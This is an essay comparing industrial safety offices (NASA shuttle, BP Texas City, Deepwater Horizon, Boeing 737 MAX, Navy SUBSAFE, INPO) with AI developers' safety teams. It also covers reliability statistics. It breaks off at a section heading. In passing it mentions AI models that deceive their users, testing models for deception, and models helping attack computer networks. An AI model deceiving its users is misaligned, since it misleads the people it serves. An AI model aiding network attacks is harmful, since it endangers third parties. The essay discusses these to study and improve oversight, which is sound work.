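# Aviation, spaceflight and energy safety offices as precedents for AI developers: what fits and what does not

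## What a safety office does and what an AI safety team does

A safety office is a unit in an industrial firm or government agency that checks work against safety requirements and reports its findings. Space agencies, aircraft makers, refineries and drilling companies have such offices, often under longer names like "safety, reliability and quality assurance" or "health, safety and environment". An AI safety team is any group at an AI developer that studies, tests for or guards against harm from the developer's models. People compare the two mostly when a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) dissolves or reorganizes such a team, as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has done more than once since 2024. The comparison draws on a small set of disasters in aviation, spaceflight and energy, and official inquiries into several of them held that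 the people responsible for safety had lost staff, rank or independence beforehand and that this loss had contributed to the accident.

### An ordinary week in a safety office

Most of a safety office's work is routine. Staff inspect equipment, review requests to depart from a requirement, keep track of things that went wrong, sign or refuse to sign the papers that let work go ahead, and report their findings to more senior people. NASA's space shuttle program is an unusually well-documented example because the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) both examined its safety organization in detail.

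NASA required an inspector to look at the work at certain points in the preparation of each shuttle. In the years before the loss of Columbia, it cut the number of these mandatory inspections by more than half. Refineries do much of their inspecting through audits, which a 1992 process safety rule from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires every three years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the federal investigation of the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, describes two of these audits. Auditors from other BP sites spent a week there in 2001 and again in 2004, and looked mainly at management systems, not at what operators did. Fixing problems was evidently harder than finding them. In 2001, the auditors found that 9 percent of the recommendations from past hazard reviews were still open, some of them from 1993.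 In 2004, 20 percent of the open action items were past their due dates.

Reviewing exceptions takes more judgment. Shuttle engineers sorted every component by the consequences of its failure. Criticality 1 meant loss of life or of the vehicle, Criticality 2 meant loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 covered everything else. An added R marked a part with a backup. A part that did not meet the fail-safe requirement went into Criticality 1 and could fly only with a waiver, a written permission based on an argument for accepting the risk. Somebody has to test that argument, and test it again as flights add evidence. By 2003 there were 4,222 hazards in Criticality 1 and 1R, and 3,233 of them had waivers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that more than 36 percent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years, and took this as a sign that NASA was not closely monitoring changes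 in risk.

Tracking anomalies means recording each unexpected event and checking whether the events form a pattern. The seals on the shuttle's solid rocket boosters are the standard example. Rubber O-rings closed the joints between booster segments, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. In the first nine flights, engineers found one case of trouble in the "field joints", which crews assembled at the launch site. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the missions had field joint trouble. Nobody in the safety organization drew up the trend. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality assurance at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in charge of the boosters, told the Rogers Commission that once someone assembled the data it "just jumps off the page at you".

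Some safety procedures require a signature before a hazardous operation begins. NASA's headquarters safety office signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness before a launch. At Texas City, managers had to sign a checklist before a unit started up, confirming among other things that all non-essential people had left the area. Nobody carried out any of the checklist's steps for the start-up on the day of the explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) reported that supervisors had also signed off equipment checks that no one had done.

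A safety office's findings are useless unless they reach somebody who can act on them. In 1983, NASA changed its reporting rules, on a proposal from the safety director at the Johnson Space Center, so that the centers no longer had to report flight safety problems and trends to the shuttle program's managers. The Marshall Space Flight Center wrote monthly problem reports throughout 1984 and 1985, and none of them went to those managers. After hot gas eroded both seals of a nozzle joint on one 1985 flight, Marshall placed a "launch constraint", a formal finding serious enough to justify not launching, on the next six flights. The Rogers Commission established that nobody told higher levels of management about the constraint.

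A safety office can do all these things well and still focus on the wrong hazard. Oil companies distinguish personal safety (slips, falls, vehicle accidents) from process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and accidental releases. BP's executives saw injury statistics improve and concluded that safety was getting better, while process safety at Texas City got worse. The refinery had a process safety manager, but according to Engineers Ireland, that manager reported to a health, safety and environment manager who took little interest in process safety, rather than directly to the site leader.

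### Three kinds of AI safety work

At an AI developer the word "safety" stretches further still, and it helps to divide the work into research, assurance and operations.

Researchers on an AI safety team look for ways to make models behave as their developers intend. They may train a model on human judgments of its answers, search the network for the patterns that produce a behavior, or work out how people can supervise a model on tasks too hard for them to check. This work produces a method, and often a better model.

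Assurance is the work of judging whether a product is safe enough, as distinct from making it safer. Its main tool is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, used as evidence in safety decisions. Staff might test whether a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, or whether it can break into a computer network by itself. They write up the results in a risk report, which managers use in a release review to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they require for particular model capabilities. Assurance staff supply the findings needed to apply those rules.

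Operations staff guard a model that already exists. They monitor how customers use it, close the accounts of people who misuse it, protect its weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy) and respond when something goes wrong.

Research, assurance and operations can all address the same concern, such as a developer's fear that its models will deceive their users. Someone who studies why training produces deception, and tries to train it away, is doing research. Someone who runs a deception test on a model due for release next month, and reports that the model failed, is doing assurance. Someone who reads flagged conversations after release is doing operations. These categories describe kinds of work, and a researcher may well have invented the test that the assurance staff run.

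In these terms, an industrial safety office does mostly assurance and some operations. The Rogers Commission described Marshall's safety staff as having two duties, which were to make sure that delivered hardware met its design specifications and to act as a "watch dog" over the engineers' judgment. Redesigning a bad joint was the engineers' job. An AI developer that closes a research group therefore loses a different function from the one NASA lost when its inspectors and reliability engineers left, even if both groups had "safety" in their names.

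### The five precedents

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the Rogers Commission found that NASA had let safety staff shrink at Marshall and at headquarters while the flight rate rose, and had put safety offices under the managers whose work they checked. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch, when the booster's engineers argued against launching in the cold.

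Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program paid for its own safety oversight and so decided how much of it to buy. The board had expected to find that NASA had fixed the system after the Challenger accident in 1986. In a passage that the Center for Public Integrity reprinted, the investigators called management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

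On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up, and the escaping vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. BP had merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, in 1999. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the merged company did not keep Amoco's central safety structure. It found that the company had spread process safety staff across its divisions and replaced the formal corporate group with voluntary committees, and that the process safety function no longer reported to senior refinery executives.

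The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing eleven workers and releasing 4.9 million barrels of oil. The presidential commission on the spill blamed "a failure of management" (quoted in Mother Jones, 2011) and wrote that the companies' failures "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry" (quoted in *US final report*, Process Engineering, 2011). Its co-chairman Bob Graham added that regulators had lacked "the capacity and will" to demand better (*Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause*, University of Alaska Anchorage, 2011). These conclusions concern managers and government regulators, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when a company cuts back its own safety office.

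Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 on October 29, 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. In September 2020, the final report of the U.S. House transportation committee faulted both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One theme of the report was the conflicts of interest of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

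### Erosion, and the question it raises

Erosion is a safety function's gradual loss of staff, budget, rank, independence or authority. It can happen without anyone deciding to weaken safety, as it did with NASA's Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel. NASA set up the panel in 1974 to identify hazards to shuttle crews and advise managers on them. Its members came from engineering, project management and the astronaut office, and it had met 24 times by the end of 1978. By 1980 it had effectively stopped working. When its first chairman, Scott Simpkinson, retired in 1981, NASA merged it into a subpanel that took over neither its members nor its functions.

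NASA had always meant the panel to last only through design and flight testing, so it ended as planned. But the Rogers Commission concluded that the shuttle program then had no focal point for flight safety, and that the panel, had it survived, "might have identified" the kind of problem that destroyed Challenger. The word "might" seems about right, since the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel did survive and the Commission found no sign that it had ever looked at the booster joint.

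After the Texas City refinery explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA to require companies to check for new hazards before mergers, reorganizations, personnel changes and budget cuts. Refineries already had to carry out this check, called a "management of change" review, before they altered equipment or procedures, but BP generally did not apply it to budget cuts or changes in management structure.

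Can outsiders learn anything from these five cases about what is likely to follow when a frontier AI developer shrinks a safety team, moves it under a product manager or spreads its members across other groups?

In *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a former spacecraft test engineer who now works on AI risk standards applies the lessons of Challenger to developers of general-purpose models. The essay cites the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, who found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The essay argues that AI developers are also in a hurry, build things they do not fully understand, and need a culture that puts safety ahead of the schedule. This argument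 about haste and ignorance is reasonable, but it covers little about the safety staff themselves or what would change if they left.

### The usual contrast

People who doubt the comparison tend to rest their case on three differences between industry and AI.

The most commonly cited difference is that an industrial safety office checks work against requirements written beforehand. The OSHA process safety rule lists fourteen elements that a refinery must have in place, and a space shuttle part had to meet the fail-safe requirement or get a waiver. On this view, an AI safety team has no comparable requirements to check against, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model is safe.

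Another difference is outside regulation. The FAA's Office of Aviation Safety certifies aircraft, pilots, mechanics and airlines and is responsible for the safety rules, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024). If an aircraft maker's own safety staff don't raise a problem, an FAA official with legal powers may still object. The argument is that an AI safety team, by contrast, answers only to its employer.

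The remaining difference is in how things fail. A refinery explosion happens at a known time and place and leaves wreckage and identifiable victims, and investigators can trace it back to a miscalibrated gauge and a lost reporting line. According to this argument, harm from an AI model may be spread across many users or go unnoticed, and people can dispute afterwards whether the model caused it.

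Each of these differences rests on two claims, that industry has something and that AI developers lack it, and either could be wrong. It is also unclear what the differences imply. A skeptic can argue that an office with no standard to apply and no accidents to count does a different job from NASA's, so its decline predicts nothing. Someone more worried can accept the same premises and conclude that a developer's own safety staff matter more than a refinery's, because no inspector would come in after them.

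## How a safety lesson is carried from one industry to another

Whether the Challenger accident is a relevant warning for AI developers depends on how its cause is described. Nothing at a software company corresponds to a rubber seal that was too cold and stiff to hold back hot gas. But the accident can also be attributed to managers who took each flight that survived a damaged seal as evidence that damaged seals were acceptable, and people in any line of work can reason that way.

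### Mechanisms and conditions

A lesson from an accident is usually a claim about a mechanism, the steps by which one event led to another. Mechanisms work only under certain conditions. To decide whether a lesson applies in another industry, one can write down the mechanism, list the conditions it needs, and check whether they hold there. Other differences between the two industries do not affect whether the lesson applies.

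One finding about the shuttle program was that it paid for its own safety oversight. This arrangement can weaken oversight because managers who are short of money buy less checking, so fewer people look for problems and more go unnoticed. For this to happen, the managers must control the budget of the people who check their work and be under pressure to save money or time. There must also be no one else doing the same checks, because an outside inspector might catch what the safety staff missed. None of these conditions is specific to spaceflight, and an outsider could in principle find out whether each holds at an AI developer.

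The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote the best-known study of the Challenger launch decision, calls her method of making such comparisons analogical theorizing and describes it in *Theorizing Disaster* (2004). A researcher compares similar events in different social settings and revises an explanation from one setting where it fails in the other. Because Vaughan had studied corporate crime, she expected to find that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules. NASA's safety waivers looked like proof until she learned that the rules allowed them and that the managers had followed the procedure. That misfit led her to the idea of the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing bad has followed.

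Engineers and managers also carry practices and evidence between settings, sometimes without checking whether the conditions match. NASA cut its mandatory shuttle inspections partly to match ISO 9000 and 9001, international quality standards common in manufacturing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that those industrial settings were very different from the shuttle's. A factory that makes the same part thousands of times can learn a lot by monitoring its process, but NASA was preparing only a handful of vehicles. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing argued to regulators that the flight-control software later involved in the 737 MAX crashes had already worked well on a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that nobody told the pilots about.

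A warning from aviation may apply to an AI developer even if aviation's remedy would be useless there, because the two depend on different conditions. Staff can get used to a fault when it usually does no harm and they have a reason to carry on. A remedy such as a mandatory inspection works only if somebody knows what a good part looks like.

### The Columbia board's comparisons

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was mainly looking for remedies. Its members called Vaughan as a witness and read the research on accidents, which included two schools of thought. High reliability theory holds that a well-designed and well-managed organization can compensate for human error and avoid catastrophe. Normal accident theory holds that complex organizations running risky technology will eventually fail, and that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. The board decided that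 neither theory entirely fit the accident and borrowed from both.

The board then compared NASA with three organizations, two of them in the US Navy, that had aimed for accident-free operation and had mostly achieved it. It justified the Navy comparison by noting that spacecraft and submarines both operate in hazardous environments, use complex and dangerous systems, and carry out missions of national importance.

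The Navy created SUBSAFE, its program for keeping submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding, within two months of losing the submarine Thresher and the 129 people aboard in 1963. According to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Navy had lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified. The program divides authority among three groups. Managers responsible for a ship's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a safety authority enforces compliance, with few waivers granted.

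Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident by 2003. Its director serves for at least eight years, and its staff record the reason for every technical requirement. When nobody offers a dissenting opinion, management must examine the question critically itself. Naval Reactors also learned more from Challenger than NASA did. It had trained over 5,000 people on the accident's lessons since 1996, while the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had not used any of its past accidents to teach new engineers.

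The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center, checks rockets for the US Air Force. Its engineers follow a launch from the design requirements onward, then write a letter stating that they have independently verified the vehicle as ready. The board credited this process with a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets, payloads and budgets, so the independent check probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

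The board acknowledged in a single clause that these organizations differed from NASA in size, complexity and mission. It concentrated on how, in all of them, the people who owned the technical requirements did not answer to the managers who had to meet a schedule. Its proposal for an independent technical authority at NASA came from this comparison.

The board's reasoning is plausible, but the board did not examine the conditions one by one. It described SUBSAFE's requirements as achievable, so the Navy can refuse most waivers. NASA's heavy use of waivers may show poor discipline, or it may show that the shuttle could not have flown under its own rules. In the second case, a new authority would have had to approve most of the same waivers or ground the fleet. SUBSAFE was also relatively immune to budget pressure, and NASA could not gain that immunity by reorganizing.

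### Could oil companies copy the nuclear industry?

The Deepwater Horizon commission was more explicit about what might not transfer between industries. It considered whether oil companies could copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that the American nuclear industry set up in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

INPO inspects each nuclear site every two years. A team of about 20 spends two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and another week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. A third of the inspectors are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for that one inspection. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president meets privately with the chief executives of the 26 utilities and reveals every grade.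 An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why at the meeting.

Besides this embarrassment, a poorly graded utility faces financial and legal pressure. The industry's mutual insurer charges lower premiums for plants with better grades, and it would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO. INPO also tells the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about serious problems at plants. In the 1980s, INPO inspectors reported problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The regulator shut the plant down, an INPO panel condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

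The commission thought that oil companies, like nuclear utilities, could afford such a body and had a reason to want one, because one company's disaster hurts all of them. Both industries also need the government's permission to operate. But the oil industry has many more projects and companies, and its technology and working conditions vary far more, which made executives worry about exposing proprietary techniques, as World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. An Oil & Gas Journal commentary added that drilling operations move around and that joint action by oil executives raises antitrust concerns, which are less of a problem for regulated utilities.

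Each of these differences weakens a particular part of the INPO model. Ranking executives in front of their peers works when there are 26 of them, but gets harder with hundreds of operators and contractors. Borrowing inspectors from other companies works when the plants are similar and the owners don't mind a visit from a competitor's engineer. Frontier AI developers would fall somewhere in between, since they are few enough to meet in one room but compete directly and keep their methods secret.

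The commission concluded that the oil industry should follow INPO's basic principles without copying the institution in full. It insisted that self-policing could only supplement government regulation, and cited two voluntary programs that had failed. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks, under a program its chairman declared a failure four years later. Electric utilities managed their coal ash under a voluntary plan until a dam broke in Tennessee in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons of it. The commission doubted that the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the industry's safety standards, could be trusted with self-policing, because it was also the industry's main lobbyist.

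Others treated the commission's lessons with similar care. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) likened the oil industry's task to the one nuclear power had faced, but noted significant differences between the two. Morse, of the British rail industry's safety body RSSB, summarized the commission's report for railway staff in *BP Deepwater Horizon* and phrased the possible lessons as questions. Next to the passage on the banks, he asked how well the rail industry's own risk management anticipated major shocks.

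### Four mechanisms at AI developers

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic attempt to apply research on disasters to frontier AI developers. They take four mechanisms from studies of Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and argue that all four are visible at AI developers today.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to prove the danger. Barkett and colleagues point to competition between frontier developers and rivalry between the United States and China as sources of this pressure. They use the term "false assurance from prior success" for the belief that the absence of disaster shows a system is safe. An AI developer would make this mistake if it relaxed about its next model because the last one passed its evaluations and caused no trouble after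 release, even though the next one may be much more capable.

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for how divisions of labor and reporting lines keep safety information from those who could act on it, without anyone meaning to hide it. At Three Mile Island, operators handled small faults informally and nobody analyzed them together. Barkett and colleagues think the separation of safety teams, product teams and leadership has a similar effect at AI developers. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, in which a regulator becomes a collaborator of the companies it regulates. Barkett and colleagues cite Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX and compare it with AI developers that write and enforce their own safety frameworks.

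The four don't fit AI developers equally well. False assurance needs only a danger that is rarely visible and people who treat uneventful occasions as evidence of safety, and both are easy to find at an AI developer. The case for structural secrecy is weaker. Barkett and colleagues rely partly on the public departures of safety researchers who said that products had come before safety. But one of them, Jan Leike, was an OpenAI executive as well as its head of alignment (the work of making models behave as intended). His departure suggests that OpenAI's leaders heard the concern and disagreed with it. NASA's senior managers, by contrast, never learned of the launch constraint on the booster joint.

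Erosion of oversight is an odd description of AI, a field that never had much oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, had powers and expertise that it could gradually hand over. Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic by historical standards". Normalization of deviance is hard to apply for a similar reason, because it requires an existing norm to depart from. Barkett and colleagues answer that where no mature standard exists, industry practice becomes the baseline, so a practice that would look deviant elsewhere becomes the standard. That could be worse than drift, but it is a different mechanism, and investigators looking for a widening gap between rules and practice would not find one.

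Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Full evidence of normalization appears only after a disaster, so what they see at AI developers is consistent with their account but doesn't prove it. Researchers leaving and safety frameworks changing could also mean that companies are learning, and they propose using the direction and timing of policy changes as a partial test to distinguish learning from normalization. Their framework comes from physical engineering, where an inspector can measure a worn seal, but in AI it is often unclear whether odd behavior is a warning or normal. They also concede that AI developers are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, and that it is hard to show that this awareness is insufficient.

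### How new is AI?

Kroll and colleagues think AI developers exaggerate how unusual their problem is, and write that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment". In their view, safety depends on the whole system, including the model, the organization, its incentives and the people who use the product. Model developers mostly test components. A model can do well on a safety benchmark and still cause harm in use, just as the Chernobyl reactor exploded under operators who insisted they had followed procedure.

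One example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers used past spending to measure how ill a patient was. Structural inequality means less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still made this mistake, which is a familiar kind of engineering error.

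Software companies have successfully adopted something like an industrial safety discipline in site reliability engineering, the practice, well known from Google, of assigning engineers to keep large online services running. Its main tool is an error budget. If a service is supposed to be available 99.9 percent of the time, the budget is the remaining 0.1 percent, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. When outages use up the budget, the company delays new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterward.

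This shows that "software is different" is a poor excuse. But the error budget relies on conditions that AI safety may not meet. Engineers can count minutes of downtime, and a company that loses customers during an outage has its own reasons to prevent one. Nobody has an equally good way to count the harm from a model that deceives its users or helps someone attack a network, and much of that harm would fall on people outside the company. Kroll and colleagues concede that reliability engineering accepts some failure while safety work tries to avoid defined losses altogether, and that outside pressure is needed where a company's interests conflict with safety. They also set aside the question of catastrophic risk from future AI, which they regard as a distraction. Their argument is therefore strongest for deployed products, and it leaves out some of the dangers that frontier developers set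 up safety teams to study.

### Practices that staff perform for show

A skeptic can agree with all these warnings and still doubt that the remedies will work in AI development. Checklists help in aviation because pilots repeat well-understood tasks and can rehearse emergencies in a simulator, but much AI research is not like that. If a developer imports burdensome procedures that don't suit the work, staff will learn to fill in the forms and ignore them. Ignoring safety procedures then becomes normal, which is what the developer wanted to prevent. On this view, only a few habits are worth borrowing, such as letting staff report mistakes without punishment and teaching junior people to contradict a senior colleague who is making a mistake, as airlines do with flight crews.

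Kroll and colleagues share much of this worry, and they call the result symbolic compliance. They warn that a company can't install a safety culture like software, and that documents about a model may be only a ritual. Even appointing an official critic may achieve little, since experiments on group decisions show that a devil's advocate has limited influence when the group knows the dissent isn't sincere.

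Procedures can become empty even when they fit the job. At Texas City, the start-up checklist suited the work, but nobody carried out its steps. The objection about poor fit also applies to some AI safety work more than the rest. Researchers exploring why a model behaves strangely may have no use for a checklist, but staff who test new models before release or protect their weights repeat much of the same work with each model.

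Comparisons can be useful even when no practice transfers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI, most of them about weapons, strategy and international agreements. She found that authors often use the comparison in ways that don't require the two fields to be very similar. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from proposals that failed, or use the ambitious plans of the 1940s to make bold ideas easier to discuss. Many consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency and conclude that it couldn't be a direct copy because software is too hard to monitor, which Hatz counts as a lesson in itself. That seems right, but a concept or a cautionary example is no help in estimating how likely a particular developer is to have an accident.

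### The cases nobody investigates

Selection bias affects estimates of how often a shrinking safety office leads to disaster. Investigators studied the safety offices at NASA and Texas City because people had died. They had no reason to write long reports on organizations whose safety offices shrank in the same way without an accident. Barkett and colleagues say their cases show how drift works, "not how often they end in failure".

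To judge how strongly a disaster at a company with a weakened safety staff suggests that the weakness contributed, investigators need to know how common such weakness is among companies that never had a disaster. Suppose that 40 of 100 refineries have let their safety staff decline, and that two of those 40 explode. Investigators would find the decline both times and could be right that it contributed, yet the other 38 weakened refineries came to no harm. Even if the decline made no difference, two explosions would both happen at weakened refineries about 16 percent of the time. If 90 of the 100 refineries had let their staff decline, that figure would rise to about 81 percent, simply because there would be more weakened refineries.

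Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If researchers looked for it in places that already seemed troubled, these findings are weak evidence of how common it is, and more case studies of the same kind would not help. Success stories have the same weakness. The Columbia board chose SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors for their good records, and did not look for organizations that had separated technical authority from schedule pressure and failed anyway.

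Records that cover a whole industry are better evidence than a single disaster. The Deepwater Horizon commission counted 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well in the US part of the Gulf of Mexico, none of which became a major spill. It also found that, from 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked offshore were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. This comparison is decent evidence that regulation and company culture affect safety, because it doesn't begin with a disaster. But it measures deaths among workers, and BP's executives had already misjudged safety at the Texas City refinery by relying on figures for personal safety.

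INPO's grades would also be a good source, since they cover both healthy and unhealthy plants. When the commission wrote its report, 10 to 15 percent of the grades were 3 or 4. INPO does not publish them, so outsiders can't check how often a poor grade came before serious trouble.

The same problem affects judgments about a single organization over time. In November 1996, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the contract that was moving much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company and concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the desire to cut costs was eroding the program's ability to manage risk. Informed people conducted both reviews, and the shuttle flew safely for more than three years after the second.

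## Standards: written requirements and unsettled measurements

A written requirement lets someone identify a departure from it without first proving that the departure is dangerous. BP's auditors at Texas City could count overdue action items because each had a due date, and they didn't have to show that any particular delay would cause an explosion. Under aircraft design rules, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, so an engineer who finds that a vital function depends on one sensor can point to the rule. The team must then change the design, show that the failure wouldn't be catastrophic, or ask for an exception that others can read later.

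Before engineers can check a system against a requirement, somebody has to write the right one. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes how engineers do this for systems such as an autopilot. They start with the environment, including the aircraft, weather, sensors and pilots, and state what the system must do there. They look for ways it could cause harm, write safety requirements against those hazards, and check that the requirements cover all of them. This takes several rounds because a remedy can create its own hazard, as a fire-suppression system does if it fails. The engineers then specify how the system will work, build it and verify that it meets the requirements. An assurance case presents the whole argument to whoever decides whether the aircraft may enter service.

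According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents of modern aircraft have come from requirements that missed a hazard, and none has come from a failure to verify a system against its requirements. Before the 737 MAX crashes, nobody had dealt properly with the possibility of one faulty sensor. A safety office that checks only against written requirements will therefore miss any hazard the requirements omit.

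### One failure in a billion hours

Some requirements include a number. On an airliner, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean a probability of less than about one in a billion per flight hour. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a failure at that rate has about a one-in-ten chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. This works out at about nine hours of flying a day for each aircraft. The limit for each critical system has to be very low because an airliner has many of them.

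A reliability requirement needs the right unit as well as the right number. Littlewood and Strigini write that a failure rate per hour suits a system that constantly controls something dangerous, while a reactor's emergency shutdown system needs a probability of failure each time it is needed. For flight controls, a rate per flight may make more sense, since the risk is highest at takeoff and landing.

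AI developers have not agreed on a unit for measuring failure rates. They could count harmful failures per conversation, per hour of work by an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), or per year that a model is on the market. Even at one failure per million conversations, a model used in a billion conversations would fail 1,000 times.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a product fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of one clean use is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n trials without a failure, a tester wants to know how large p could be before such a clean record becomes surprising. The usual convention draws the line at 5 percent, so the tester solves

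(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

For 300 clean evaluation runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 percent. A product that failed 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 runs only about one time in twenty. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. A product that fails once in every thousand uses would pass all 300 runs about three times in four, and then fail about 1,000 times in its first million uses. Smaller samples give weaker bounds. The Shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger could only rule out a failure rate above about 12 percent.

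The same reasoning works for hours instead of trials. If failures occur at a constant rate, t hours without one put an upper bound of about 3/t on the rate per hour. To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, an aircraft maker would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and they doubted that budgets would often cover more than ten units.

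Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another t hours. That observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on a billion more. Someone who has tested a program for only a thousand hours and claims that it will probably last a million must have believed roughly that before the test began.

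### Testing the parts and calculating the whole

Engineers get around this limit by analyzing the design. Suppose an aircraft loses a function only if three separate units fail in the same hour, and each unit fails about once in a thousand hours. If the units fail independently, the chance of losing all three in an hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. Supporting the one-in-a-thousand figure for one type of unit takes only about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, which ten units on a test bench can complete in under two weeks.

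The multiplication is valid only if nothing makes the units fail together. If a fire that destroys all three breaks out once in a million hours, the real failure rate is about a thousand times the calculated one. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure. They also add margins, keep designs simple and depart as little as possible from earlier designs that worked.

Most of these methods work less well for software. Every copy of a program contains the same design faults, so three computers that run it can all fail on the same input. A steel beam that holds twice the expected load will also hold the expected load, but a program that handles heavy use can still fail on one unusual combination of inputs. Manufacturers can ask separate teams to write different versions. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which this helped, but much less than it would have if the versions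 had failed independently. Some inputs are difficult for everybody, so different teams make mistakes in the same places.

The airliner requirement that Littlewood and Strigini quote therefore excludes software faults from the one-in-a-billion figure. Aircraft software has to meet rules about how its makers write, review and test it. One such standard, DO-178B, required a very expensive kind of test coverage before studies had established its benefits. *Design for validation* reports that the British aviation authority certified the Airbus A320, which depended on digital flight controls, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar compromise in IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems in many industries. The standard strongly recommends statistical testing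 for the most critical software, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

The airliner figure is a real standard for hardware but an aspiration for software. Confidence in aircraft software comes mostly from a disciplined process and a long record without accidents from programming errors. Frontier AI developers have neither a process that old nor a comparable record.

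### Where AI evaluations fall short of the bound

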